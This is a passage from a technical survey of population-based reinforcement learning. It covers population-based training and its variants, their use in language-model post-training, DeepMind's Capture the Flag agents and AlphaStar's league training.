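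Defenders can also say that low exploitability is only one goal. An equilibrium strategy wins little from a weak opponent, while a population of specialists contains policies that exploit particular mistakes. PSRO's results against fixed opponents in Leduc poker support this, as do the programs in *Code-Space Response Oracles* that beat the always-calling player by more than the equilibrium did. For someone building a poker bot to play the public, winning more from weak players may matter more than removing the last few hundredths of exploitability.

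Low exploitability offers less protection outside two-player zero-sum games. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents on laser tag, in which players score by tagging each other in a small maze, and then swapped players between separate training runs. On the largest map, agents trained without a population scored a combined 20.2 points when they had learned together and 5.7 when they came from different runs. Agents trained with the parallel version of PSRO scored 18.7 and 15.9. Training with a population therefore slightly lowered scores between agents that had learned together, but it prevented most of the drop between agents from different runs.

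## Population-based training on single-agent tasks

In fictitious play and PSRO, the members of a population serve as one another's opponents. Population-based training (PBT) also works on tasks without opponents. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune hyperparameters. Their agents played Atari games and explored 3D mazes, each in its own copy of the game, and shared only their scores, network weights and hyperparameters.

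In 2017, engineers mostly chose hyperparameters in one of two ways. Random search trains many agents in parallel with random settings and keeps the best one, so most of the computation goes into agents that nobody uses. Sequential tuning uses the result of each finished run to choose the settings for the next, which works better but takes many times as long as a single run. Both usually fix the settings or their schedule in advance, although the best learning rate often changes as an agent improves. PBT starts like random search, but moves computation from weak agents to strong ones and changes the settings during training.

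### The algorithm

Each agent repeats five steps:

1. **Step.** The agent trains by reinforcement learning with its current hyperparameters.
2. **Evaluate.** The agent averages its reward over its last ten games.
3. **Ready.** Once it has trained for a set period since its last change (1 to 10 million actions in these experiments), the agent compares its score with those of the others.
4. **Exploit.** If the agent is in the bottom 20%, it picks a random agent from the top 20% and copies its weights and hyperparameters. Otherwise it goes on training unchanged.
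5. **Explore.** An agent that has just copied another multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and returns to training.

With 40 agents, for example, the bottom eight copy from the top eight. If the agent in 35th place copies the agent in third place, whose learning rate is 0.0004, it continues with a rate of 0.00032 or 0.00048. If agents with lower rates keep performing better, ten 20% cuts in a row reduce the rate to about a tenth of its original value, producing a schedule that nobody set in advance.

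The process needs no central program. Agents save their scores and checkpoints to shared storage and read each other's when needed, so the whole search takes about as long as training one agent. The score in the second step can also be something the learning rule cannot optimise directly. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained networks to predict words but selected them by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

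### A worked example with two workers

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate PBT with a problem that has only two parameters, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. The true score is

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2),$$

which is highest, at 1.2, when both parameters are zero. The workers can measure this score but cannot train on it. They train on a substitute, $1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, in which $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Worker A has $h = (1, 0)$, so its training shrinks $\theta_0$ and leaves $\theta_1$ alone. Worker B has $h = (0, 1)$ and does the opposite. Both start at (0.9, 0.9), where the true score is −0.42.

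Working alone, A ends at (0, 0.9) and B at (0.9, 0), and each scores 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. Now suppose that after every four training steps the weaker worker copies the other's parameters but keeps its own hyperparameters. For simplicity, assume that four steps halve whichever parameter a worker is training, and that B copies A when they tie.

| Round | Worker A | Worker B | Best score with copying | Best score without copying |
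|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.45, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.45) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.225, 0.9) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 3 | (0.225, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.225) | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 4 | (0.113, 0.45) | (0.225, 0.225) | 1.10 | 0.39 |

With copying, the score keeps rising towards 1.2 because each worker builds on the other's progress. In the original experiment, the weaker worker also changed its training direction slightly. When Jaderberg and colleagues tested copying and this change separately, copying produced most of the gain.

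The example works only because the workers keep different hyperparameters. If B had copied A's hyperparameters too, both workers would have shrunk only $\theta_0$ forever, because multiplying $h_1$ by 0.8 or 1.2 would have left it at zero.

### Results against random search

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search using the same number of workers and the same amount of training for each. The scores are for the best agent in each population, as a percentage of human performance.

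| Tasks | Workers | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D mazes, memory and navigation tasks) | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| 4 Atari games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| 6 StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |

The DeepMind Lab gains varied by level. PBT did slightly worse than random search on two of the 15 levels and tied on one. In a maze where the agent must remember where a goal is, the score rose from 114 to 149. There, PBT gradually increased the unroll length, the number of consecutive steps from which the network learns at once, which helped the agent use its memory. In the StarCraft mini-games, where PBT adjusted only the learning rate, the average number of marines built rose from 0.17 to 0.37, while the score for collecting minerals and gas stayed at about 3,345.

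Some of PBT's improvement over random search comes from exploiting luck. Two agents with identical settings can perform very differently because one happened to find a reward early. Random search keeps training the unlucky agent, while PBT replaces it with a copy of the lucky one.

### What each part contributes

The Atari experiments also tested how large a population PBT needs. The table shows PBT's gain over random search with the same number of workers, calculated from the average scores of three runs.

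| Workers | Amidar | Gravitar | Ms. Pac-Man | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13% | +4% | −2% | +7% |
| 20 | +49% | +8% | +8% | +18% |
| 40 | +41% | +12% | +32% | +7% |
| 80 | +47% | +26% | +38% | +6% |

PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games when it used 10 workers. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that populations of 10 or fewer are unreliable, that 20 to 40 workers are enough for consistent gains, and that each further worker adds less.

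Another test, on four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 workers, switched off parts of the algorithm. Full PBT beat random search on all four levels. A version that copied only weights beat it on two, and a version that copied and changed only hyperparameters beat it on just one. Without weight copying, a struggling agent gets better hyperparameters but keeps its poor policy, which may already be stuck.

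Jaderberg and colleagues started new runs with the hyperparameters fixed at the values PBT had reached by the end of training. These runs did worse than full PBT, so the benefit came partly from changing the hyperparameters during training.

### Greediness

PBT selects agents by their current scores, so it favours changes that raise scores quickly. The usual example is lowering a high learning rate, which immediately makes an agent's play less erratic but slows its learning.

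Suppose an agent with a high rate gains 2 points of skill per round but scores 5 points below its skill, while an agent with a low rate gains 0.5 points per round and scores 1 point below. Both start with a skill of 50. After one round the high-rate agent scores 47 and the low-rate agent 49.5, so the high-rate agent copies the low-rate agent. Any agent that later tries a high rate loses its next comparison too. After 20 rounds the population scores 59. An agent that kept the high rate for 19 rounds and lowered it for the last would have scored 87.5.

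Copying also reduces variety. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees of their Atari and image-generation populations and found that every final agent descended from one initial agent. This is bound to happen eventually, because copying can end lines of descent but not start new ones. They noted that several lines survived for a long time before one took over. But if the winner's early lead came from a habit that limits later progress, the whole population inherits that habit.

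The 2017 experiments did not run long enough to show how much this matters. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained 32 agents at a time on five simulated robots, with selection every million steps, and continued to a billion steps. These are typical rewards over seven repetitions:

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps |
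|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

PBT was ahead on three robots at 50 million steps, but at a billion steps it was ahead only on Hopper, by less than 1%. On Walker2D it barely improved between those two points. One Humanoid population stopped improving after 340 million steps, once its learning rate had collapsed. Doulazmi and colleagues mention running on one leg as a typical trap for Humanoid, because an agent that tries to change its gait falls over and loses reward.

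They also ran PBT with every hyperparameter fixed, so agents copied only weights. On some robots, PBT still did worse than 32 independent agents, which shows that losing variety can hurt performance even when the learning rate cannot collapse.

### FIRE PBT

Dalibard and Jaderberg, two of the original DeepMind researchers, had already tried to fix the problem in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). Their method, FIRE PBT, judges some agents by how fast they can improve instead of by their current scores. They assume that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

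FIRE PBT divides the population into groups. The bottom group runs ordinary PBT, ranking agents by their current score. Each higher group is the "parent" of the one below it and is meant to produce weights that do well when training continues with the lower group's hyperparameters. Extra workers called evaluators test this by copying a parent agent's weights and training them with the hyperparameters of the best agent in the group below. The faster an evaluator improves, the higher the parent agent ranks in its own group. If the evaluator clearly overtakes the best agent in the group below, that agent copies the evaluator's weights.

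In the learning-rate example, the high-rate agent would belong to the parent group. After two rounds it has a skill of 54 and scores 49, behind the low-rate agent's 50. An evaluator that copies the high-rate agent's weights and trains for one round at the low rate reaches a skill of 54.5 and scores 53.5, while the low-rate agent scores 50.5. The low-rate group then copies the evaluator's better weights, and the high-rate group keeps learning fast.

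Dalibard and Jaderberg first compared FIRE PBT with PBT on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task, using each method to tune the learning rate with 50 workers. They then trained new networks from scratch with the schedules each method found. PBT's schedules gave 71.7% accuracy and FIRE PBT's gave 76.5%, compared with 76.6% for a schedule designed by human experts. With 22 workers, FIRE PBT's schedules still gave 76.0%. On two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher rewards than PBT or random search, over three runs of each method.

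The method has its own settings, including the number of groups and how long a parent agent should train before its first test. Dalibard and Jaderberg set that training time by checking how quickly the group below settled on its hyperparameters, which brings back some of the manual work that PBT was meant to remove. Few others have compared against the method. Doulazmi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it had no public code and the published description omitted key details.

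### How often to select

Lengthening the time between comparisons is a simpler remedy. In the learning-rate example, the high-rate agent wins by 51 to 50.5 if the comparison comes after three rounds instead of one. But with rarer comparisons, bad agents run for longer, and with none, PBT becomes random search.

Doulazmi and colleagues' version of PBT splits 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A weak agent can copy a better one from another group. It takes both weights and hyperparameters from a slower group but only weights from a faster one, so that a collapsed learning rate cannot spread. After a billion steps, this method beat random search and ordinary PBT on all five robots, scoring 23,793 on Humanoid and 9,545 on Walker2D.

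Other versions of PBT replace the random 0.8 and 1.2 factors with a statistical model that predicts which settings will improve the score. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five versions of PBT and found that those with such models tend to be greedier than the others. Earlier researchers had claimed that these versions approach the best possible schedule, but Chebykin and colleagues showed that the guarantee holds only for the greedy schedule, which makes the best choice at each stage without looking further ahead. Predicting short-term gains more accurately helps only when those gains are the right thing to pursue, and they found no version that was best both when this was the case and when it was not.

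Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) then tried to set the interval automatically in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*. Their method first compares networks after every 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, it restarts with an interval twice as long. Half the networks restart from random weights, and the rest from a shrunken copy of good weights with noise added. In tests on eight tasks with only eight networks, it beat five earlier versions of PBT whose intervals had not been tuned for the task. When the best interval was chosen for each task, which took four times the computation, one earlier version scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. FIRE PBT came last, probably because eight networks are too few to divide into groups.

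### Populations of language models

In 2026 researchers began applying PBT to language models. A program checks the models' answers and rewards correct ones. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a model in parallel and changed the 2017 rules in two main ways.

The first change is to compare learners that have used the same amount of computing time. Hyperparameters can change the computing time per training step by orders of magnitude, so comparing the latest checkpoints would favour learners that had used more of it. The other change makes copying rarer, because short tests of language models are noisy. Only learners in the bottom quarter can be changed. Those slightly behind the best keep their weights and get altered hyperparameters, and only those far behind copy another learner's weights.

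The clearest results come from a set of logic puzzles. Xu and colleagues started one experiment from carefully tuned hyperparameters and another from plausible but poor ones, with too high a learning rate. The table gives accuracy near the end of training, and "best" means the learner that did best on a separate validation set.

| Method | Tuned start: average | Tuned start: best | Poor start: average | Poor start: best |
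|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| PBT, copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| PBT, copying and altered settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

From the poor start, independent runs improved at first and then got much worse, while PBT recovered almost completely. Most of the recovery came from copying, as in the two-worker example. From the tuned start, PBT improved the best of the eight models by 0.1 points. On this task PBT mainly protected against bad settings, though the gaps were larger on the three other benchmarks. The population of eight is below the minimum that Jaderberg and colleagues recommended in 2017, so their recommendation does not apply to every kind of training.

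*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed to train a population of language models. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up tens of gigabytes, so eight of them are hard to fit on one machine. PopuLoRA keeps a single frozen copy of the model and gives each member of the population an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the shared model behaves. Each adapter takes up a few tens of megabytes, and training updates only the adapters.

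Four adapters are teachers, which invent programming problems, and four are students, which solve them. A teacher's reward is the share of the student's attempts that fail, but the reward is zero if they all fail, which discourages impossible problems. Every ten training steps, "children" of the strongest adapters replace the weakest quarter of each group. Some children are altered copies of one parent, and others combine the weights of two. In a separate test, children took 10 to 20 steps to get back to their parents' level, so some may still have been recovering at the next replacement.

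The baseline was a single adapter that invented problems and solved them itself. It drifted towards problems it could easily solve, some as trivial as multiplying a number by three, and its success rate was nearly perfect. The population's problems became more complex throughout training. On outside tests, the population's average member beat the baseline, scoring 27.0% against 17.3% on a set of competitive programming problems and averaging 38.2% against 34.1% across seven mathematics benchmarks.

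Each adapter received as much training as the baseline, so the population received eight times as much in total, but this took only 1.31 times as long because the adapters shared the frozen model. The gains may also come less from the population than from separating the roles of teacher and student. One teacher and one student already beat the baseline on most benchmarks, and Castanyer and colleagues call this separation the primary driver of the gains.

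Shared models also let researchers encourage variety directly with little extra compute. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes five adapters that solve the same problems on one frozen model. Each adapter's training signal includes a term that rewards differences in behaviour. PBT, by contrast, reduces variety each time it copies a successful agent.

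In PopuLoRA, a student's score depends on which teacher it faces, so the method has to rate members of the population by their results against one another. The same is true when PBT trains agents that compete in a game, such as the thirty agents DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag.

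## Capture the Flag with thirty agents trained together

The thirty agents learned the game at the same time, playing as one another's teammates and opponents, while population-based training (PBT) compared their results to tune how each of them learned. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the system, and *Science* published a later version in May 2019. DeepMind called the agent For The Win (FTW).

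### The game

Capture the Flag is a mode of *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter from 1999. Two teams of two play for five minutes, and the team with more captures wins. To score, a player touches the enemy flag, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be at their base. Players can "tag" opponents from a distance. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base when a player from the team that owns it touches it, but an opponent can pick it up first and keep carrying it.

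Fifteen times a second, the agent receives the picture a human player would see, reduced to 84 × 84 pixels, and chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, moving, jumping and tagging. It makes 4,500 choices a game. It has no map and cannot send messages to its teammate.

Every game takes place on a different map, so an agent gains little by memorising routes. Indoor maps are mazes of rooms and corridors. A program generates a new one for each match and rotates it at random so that agents cannot find their way by the sky. Outdoor maps are hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. DeepMind generated 1,000 of them and kept ten for testing.

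The agent's network has two recurrent parts, which carry information from one moment to the next. The fast part updates at every step, and the slow part only every 5 to 20 steps. The slow part predicts the fast part's internal state over the coming steps, and training penalizes the fast part for departing from the prediction. Jaderberg and colleagues call this arrangement a temporal hierarchy. The network also has a separate memory. On a new indoor map, once the agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly recalled memories it had formed at those entrances.

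### Two levels of learning

A single win or loss says very little about which of 4,500 choices were good, and agents that trained on the result alone learned nothing. The agents therefore needed rewards during the game. Quake's scoreboard already gives players points for certain events, and Jaderberg and colleagues worked with 13 of them. These are the standard points, from the point of view of one agent:

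| Event | The agent does it | Its teammate does it | An opponent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures a flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picks up a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tags a flag carrier | 2 | – | 0 |
| Tags a player without a flag | 1 | – | 0 |

(In the last two rows, the opponent's column covers only tags on the agent itself.) The standard points are a poor guide to winning. For example, an agent loses no points when the other team scores, so it has little reason to defend.

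Each FTW agent has its own version of this table, its internal reward. At the start, events in the first two columns have positive values and events in the last column negative ones, with random sizes between 0.1 and 10. Learning then happens at two levels. At the inner level, agent $p$ uses reinforcement learning to adjust its policy so as to increase

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_t)\Big],$$

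where $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, $w_p$ is the agent's internal reward for it, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count for less. At the outer level, PBT changes $w_p$ and the hyperparameters so as to increase

$$J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{the agent's team wins}).$$

Small, early rewards help because the discount $\gamma$ shrinks later ones. A capture 30 seconds away is 450 steps off, and $0.99^{450}$ is about 0.01, so its reward barely affects the present choice. A reward for picking up the flag comes much sooner, so it is discounted less.

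Such rewards can also mislead. An agent might reward itself so much for pick-ups that it keeps grabbing the flag, getting tagged and grabbing it again while its team loses. Reinforcement learning cannot correct this, because the agent's internal reward is high. PBT could not correct it by comparing internal rewards either, since an agent could double its total by doubling every value in its table. Comparing match results avoids both problems.

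Early in training, the agents' internal rewards gave a lot of weight to picking up the enemy flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opposing team capturing the flag doubled. Agents commonly followed their teammates midway through training but mostly stopped later, and they went back to defending their home base towards the end.

### Matchmaking and copying

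To set up a training game, the system picks one agent at random and then three others, favouring those with similar Elo ratings. If $p$ is the first agent's predicted chance of beating a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

An opponent the agent would beat 75% of the time gets about a third of the weight of an evenly matched one, and an opponent it would beat 90% of the time gets about an eighteenth. Close games give the learner a clearer signal, but the random draw still produces some uneven ones. The system then splits the four agents into teams at random. An agent never plays alongside a copy of itself, and its teammate in one game may be its opponent in the next.

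Elo ratings also guide which agents copy others. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so the predicted result of two copies of agent *i* against two copies of agent *j* depends on twice the difference between the two agents' ratings. The system periodically compares an agent with another in the population this way, and the weaker one may copy the other's policy, internal rewards and hyperparameters.

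It is unclear how much weaker an agent must be before it copies another. According to the preprint, an agent copies if its estimated win probability is "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would make two equal agents copy each other, since each has a 50% chance. IEEE Spectrum's report on the *Science* paper says that the weaker agent copies if its chances are less than 70% as high as the stronger one's. This puts the threshold at a 41% chance of winning, or a deficit of about 31 rating points. The rule may also have meant that the stronger agent needs a 70% chance, which would leave the weaker one 30% and a deficit of about 74 points. Either way, the weaker agent copies the stronger one, but a smaller required deficit means more copying and a faster loss of variety.

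After copying, each inherited value has a 5% chance of changing, by 20% up or down. When the slow part's update interval changes, the system instead draws a new value at random. On average, fewer than one of the 13 rewards changes per copy, whereas the 2017 version of PBT altered every hyperparameter each time. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again, which gives the new settings time to show their effect. Training lasted about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play, with 1,920 processes running matches in parallel.

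### What each part contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues trained four reduced versions of the agent and rated them in matches. They also tested these versions on "fetch", a form of the game without opponents in which two copies of the same agent collect flags on unfamiliar indoor maps. None of the versions below had practised fetch.

| Version | Trained with | Rewards | Flags per match in fetch |
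|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Its own copies | Win or loss only | – |
| Self-play with shaped rewards | Its own copies | Quake's points | 9 |
| PBT with shaped rewards | The population | Quake's points | 14 |
| FTW without the temporal hierarchy | The population | Learned | 23 |
| Full FTW | The population | Learned | 37 |

Quake's scripted bots, which have access to the full state of the game, scored 14. Replacing Quake's points with learned rewards added nine flags, and the temporal hierarchy added 14 more.

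A chart in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's post on the *Science* paper, shows the agents' ratings over training. Plain self-play stayed close to the random agent's rating of 500. Self-play with shaped rewards levelled off below the strong human players' rating. The full agent passed the average human after about 100,000 games and the strong humans after about 180,000, and finished near 1,600.

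These comparisons do not separate the effect of varied partners from the effect of automatic hyperparameter tuning. The self-play versions had a single learner, so PBT was switched off and nothing tuned their hyperparameters during training. The versions with a population had both varied partners and tuning, as well as 30 learners instead of one. An untuned baseline can make self-play look worse than it is, as Rudolph and colleagues later showed for hidden-information games. The fetch scores also suggest that unfamiliar partners were not the main problem. The self-play agent scored lowest even though its teammate in that test was a copy of itself, the only kind of teammate it had trained with.

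### Forty human players

DeepMind recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and ran five tournaments of eight players each. The participants first played two practice games against scripted bots. They then played seven games in random teams, with and against other humans, FTW agents, and FTW agents without the temporal hierarchy. They did not know which players were agents, and they could not talk to one another.

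Pairs of FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans, on maps that neither had seen before. No human pair beat a pair of FTW agents, but a human and an agent playing together beat them 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

Seven games per person are too few to rate individuals, so Jaderberg and colleagues pooled the players into a "strong" group, the best 20%, and an "average" group of everyone else. The strong group had only eight people, chosen by their results in the experiment itself. It is a reasonable benchmark for good amateurs, but gives little indication of how professional Quake players would perform.

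### Reaction time and aim

The agents had a physical advantage at short range. After an opponent came into view, FTW agents took 258 milliseconds on average to attempt a tag, while humans took 559. The agents' attempts succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. Humans did better at long range, helped by a sharper picture and finer controls. They made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

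To see how much this mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues handicapped the trained agents in games against mid-level scripted bots by discarding some of their tags. Cutting accuracy from 80% to 40% reduced the agents' win rate from 100% to 90%. With accuracy close to that of humans, they still won more often than the humans did, but their average margin in flags was about the same. Slowing successful tags to 375 milliseconds made no difference, but slowing them to 448 milliseconds reduced the win rate to 85%. Even then, the agents were much faster than humans, who needed 627 milliseconds for a successful tag. The agents might have recovered some of the loss if they had trained with the handicap.

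In a later, fairer experiment, DeepMind trained new agents whose visual input was delayed by 267 milliseconds, comparable with reported human reaction times. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as the humans did but performed more actions with the flags. So faster reactions helped the original agents but were not the main reason for their strength.

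### The two professional testers

The tournament players were strangers who could not talk and had little time to learn how the agents played. In a separate study, two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents. The testers could communicate freely and had hours to look for weaknesses.

The supplement to the 2018 preprint describes two tests. In the first, every game used one particularly complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn the agents' preferred routes, mapped them, and coordinated their flag runs to avoid them. In the second test, the map changed every game, as it had in training. The testers found no reliable strategy and won 25% of games, drew 6.3% and lost the rest.

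The preprint's main text gives a different impression by leaving out the fixed map and reporting only that "even after twelve hours of practice" the testers won 25% of games. PC Gamer's *The AI that kicked ass at Quake 3 CTF* quotes the same statement from the *Science* paper. The two accounts are consistent if the testers practised for six hours on the fixed map and for a total of twelve by the end of the second test. IEEE Spectrum also gives twelve hours as the total and six as the time they needed on the fixed map. Summaries of the study sometimes mix up the tests. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, pair the conditions of the first test with the result of the second, giving the testers six hours on a complex map and a 25% win rate.

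The second result is also less precise than it looks. The smallest number of games that produces both percentages is 16, with four wins and one draw. If the testers played only 16 games, their true win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

The fixed-map result is the closest the study comes to measuring exploitability, with the testers acting as the best-responding opponent. The agents did not learn between games, so they kept using the routes that the testers had mapped, and the testers beat them by exploiting these habits. Training had never penalized this weakness, because the agents played each other on a new map every time and could not learn an opponent's routes over many games on the same map. All thirty were also trying to win in general, and none was assigned to find out how a particular agent could be beaten, as exploiters are in the StarCraft II league.

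Random maps partly protected the agents from exploitation, because knowledge of one map doesn't help on the next. This protection came as much from the rules of the test as from the agents' policy. Many competitive games, including Quake, use a small set of fixed maps that players study for years. DeepMind's 2019 post describes agents trained on professionally designed Quake III maps, with more game modes and equipment, that were "starting to challenge" its own researchers in test matches. It does not describe another attempt to exploit them on a map the testers knew well.

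The testers also did not try to exploit an agent trained by self-play, so their results show how robust the finished agent was, but not whether training in a population had made it more robust.

### What Elo can hide in a population

FTW relied on Elo for matchmaking, copying and most of its evaluation, although a single rating cannot represent a cycle. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study of simulated soccer, shows how this can matter for a population. The study trained 32 agents in two-a-side matches with the same general approach. It drew teammates and opponents uniformly at random, and an agent could copy another if its predicted win rate against that agent was below 47%.

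PBT again changed the internal rewards during training. It first reduced the penalty for conceding a goal almost to zero and raised it again only late in training, much as FTW's penalty for enemy captures had risen later on. The agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. A reward for running towards the ball quickly lost importance, and agents that had chased the ball together began to spread out and make long passes.

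For their evaluation, Liu and colleagues held a tournament of a million matches between ten teams from earlier training runs. Three of the teams formed a cycle:

| Match | First team wins or draws |
|---|---|
| A against B | 59.7% |
| B against C | 71.1% |
| C against A | 65.3% |

B ranked first by Elo with 1,084 points and A fifth with 1,016, which made B the favourite against A. If A and B had been in the same population, the 47% rule would have allowed a copy of B to replace A, even though B struggled to beat A. The population would then have lost a useful opponent, and B would have had less incentive to fix its weakness.

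Liu and colleagues therefore judged new agents by their results against A, B and C, weighted so that adding near-copies of a team would not change the outcome. The agent with the highest Elo in a tournament among their own trained agents did not do best against those three, which they took as a sign that the training population was less varied than the three outside teams. Jaderberg and colleagues had listed the difficulty of keeping a population diverse, along with the greediness of PBT, among the limitations of their method in their 2018 preprint.

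## AlphaStar and the StarCraft II league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, in a league of agents with different goals, whereas every agent in the Capture the Flag population was trying to win. A few agents in the league tried to beat every opponent, while the others looked for weaknesses in those few or in the population as a whole. An early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professional players in December 2018. In 2019 the finished version played anonymously on the game's European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest tier of human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the finished version worked.

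### The game

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which players spend on more workers, buildings, soldiers and technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is planning.

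A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of decisions. Each time, AlphaStar chooses one of several hundred types of action, the units that will carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. This gives about 10²⁶ possible choices at each decision.

Trial and error alone works poorly in a game like StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be more effective in the long run, but the agent would need thousands of correct steps to build them and learn to fly them well. Until then it would lose more often, so reinforcement learning would push it back to ground units.

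### Learning from 971,000 human games

AlphaStar began by imitating people. DeepMind used 971,000 recordings of anonymous online games released by Blizzard, the game's publisher. All came from players with an MMR (a rating similar to Elo) above 3,500, the top 22%. For each race, a neural network learned to predict the human player's next action from everything that player had seen so far.

The network also received a summary of the human's strategy in that game, which listed the first 20 units and buildings in order and everything the player had owned at any point. This let the network imitate a rare strategy on request, when it would otherwise have mostly reproduced common ones. The summary was blank in 10% of cases so that the network could also play without one.

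DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss matches, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96%. Before any reinforcement learning, the three networks had an average rating of 3,699 on the public server, higher than 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. There was no discount for late rewards, unlike in Capture the Flag. Human play continued to influence training in two ways:

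- Every agent paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. Magnetic mirror descent has a similar pull towards a reference policy, and here the reference was human play.
- In some games, a main agent received a strategy summary from a random human recording and earned extra reward for following it.

A game is scored only at the end, so a good early attack followed by a late blunder counts as part of a loss. AlphaStar's learning rule includes an "upgoing" update to deal with this. Suppose the agent's estimate of the final result rises from 0.2 before an attack to 0.6 after it, and the agent then makes a mistake and loses. A loss scores −1, which is below 0.2, so an agent that learned from the final result would learn to avoid the attack. The upgoing update follows the game forward only while the agent's actions are at least as good as its average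 action. At the first worse action, it stops and uses the estimate from just before that action. The attack is then credited with 0.6, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

These expectations come from a value function that also receives the opponent's observations during training. Agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average against a fixed set of opponents. Agents trained without the opponent's observations won 22%, and those trained without the upgoing update won 73%.

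### The three roles

Twelve agents learned at the same time. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all of which started from the imitation network. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 of these copies, about one every 70 minutes.

The roles differ in which opponents they face, when they freeze a copy of themselves, and whether they then restart from the imitation network. In the table, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) means choosing past opponents with a probability that depends on how often the learner beats them.

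| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all checkpoints; 15% PFSP against forgotten main-agent checkpoints and past main exploiters | The current main agents; while winning under 20% of games, half the time checkpoints of the main agents | PFSP against all checkpoints |
| Freeze a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
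| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after each copy |

In self-play here, a main agent plays the current main agents of all three races, not just itself. A "forgotten" checkpoint is an earlier main agent that the current one can no longer beat. If no such checkpoints or strong exploiters exist, the 15% goes to self-play, which then makes up half of the main agent's games.

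If the main Protoss agent is slow to prepare for early attacks, a main exploiter might learn to attack in the first few minutes with everything it has, a plan that fails against an opponent who expects it. Once the exploiter beats the main agents in over 70% of games, the league keeps a frozen copy of it. The main agents then play that copy until they learn to defend. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws.

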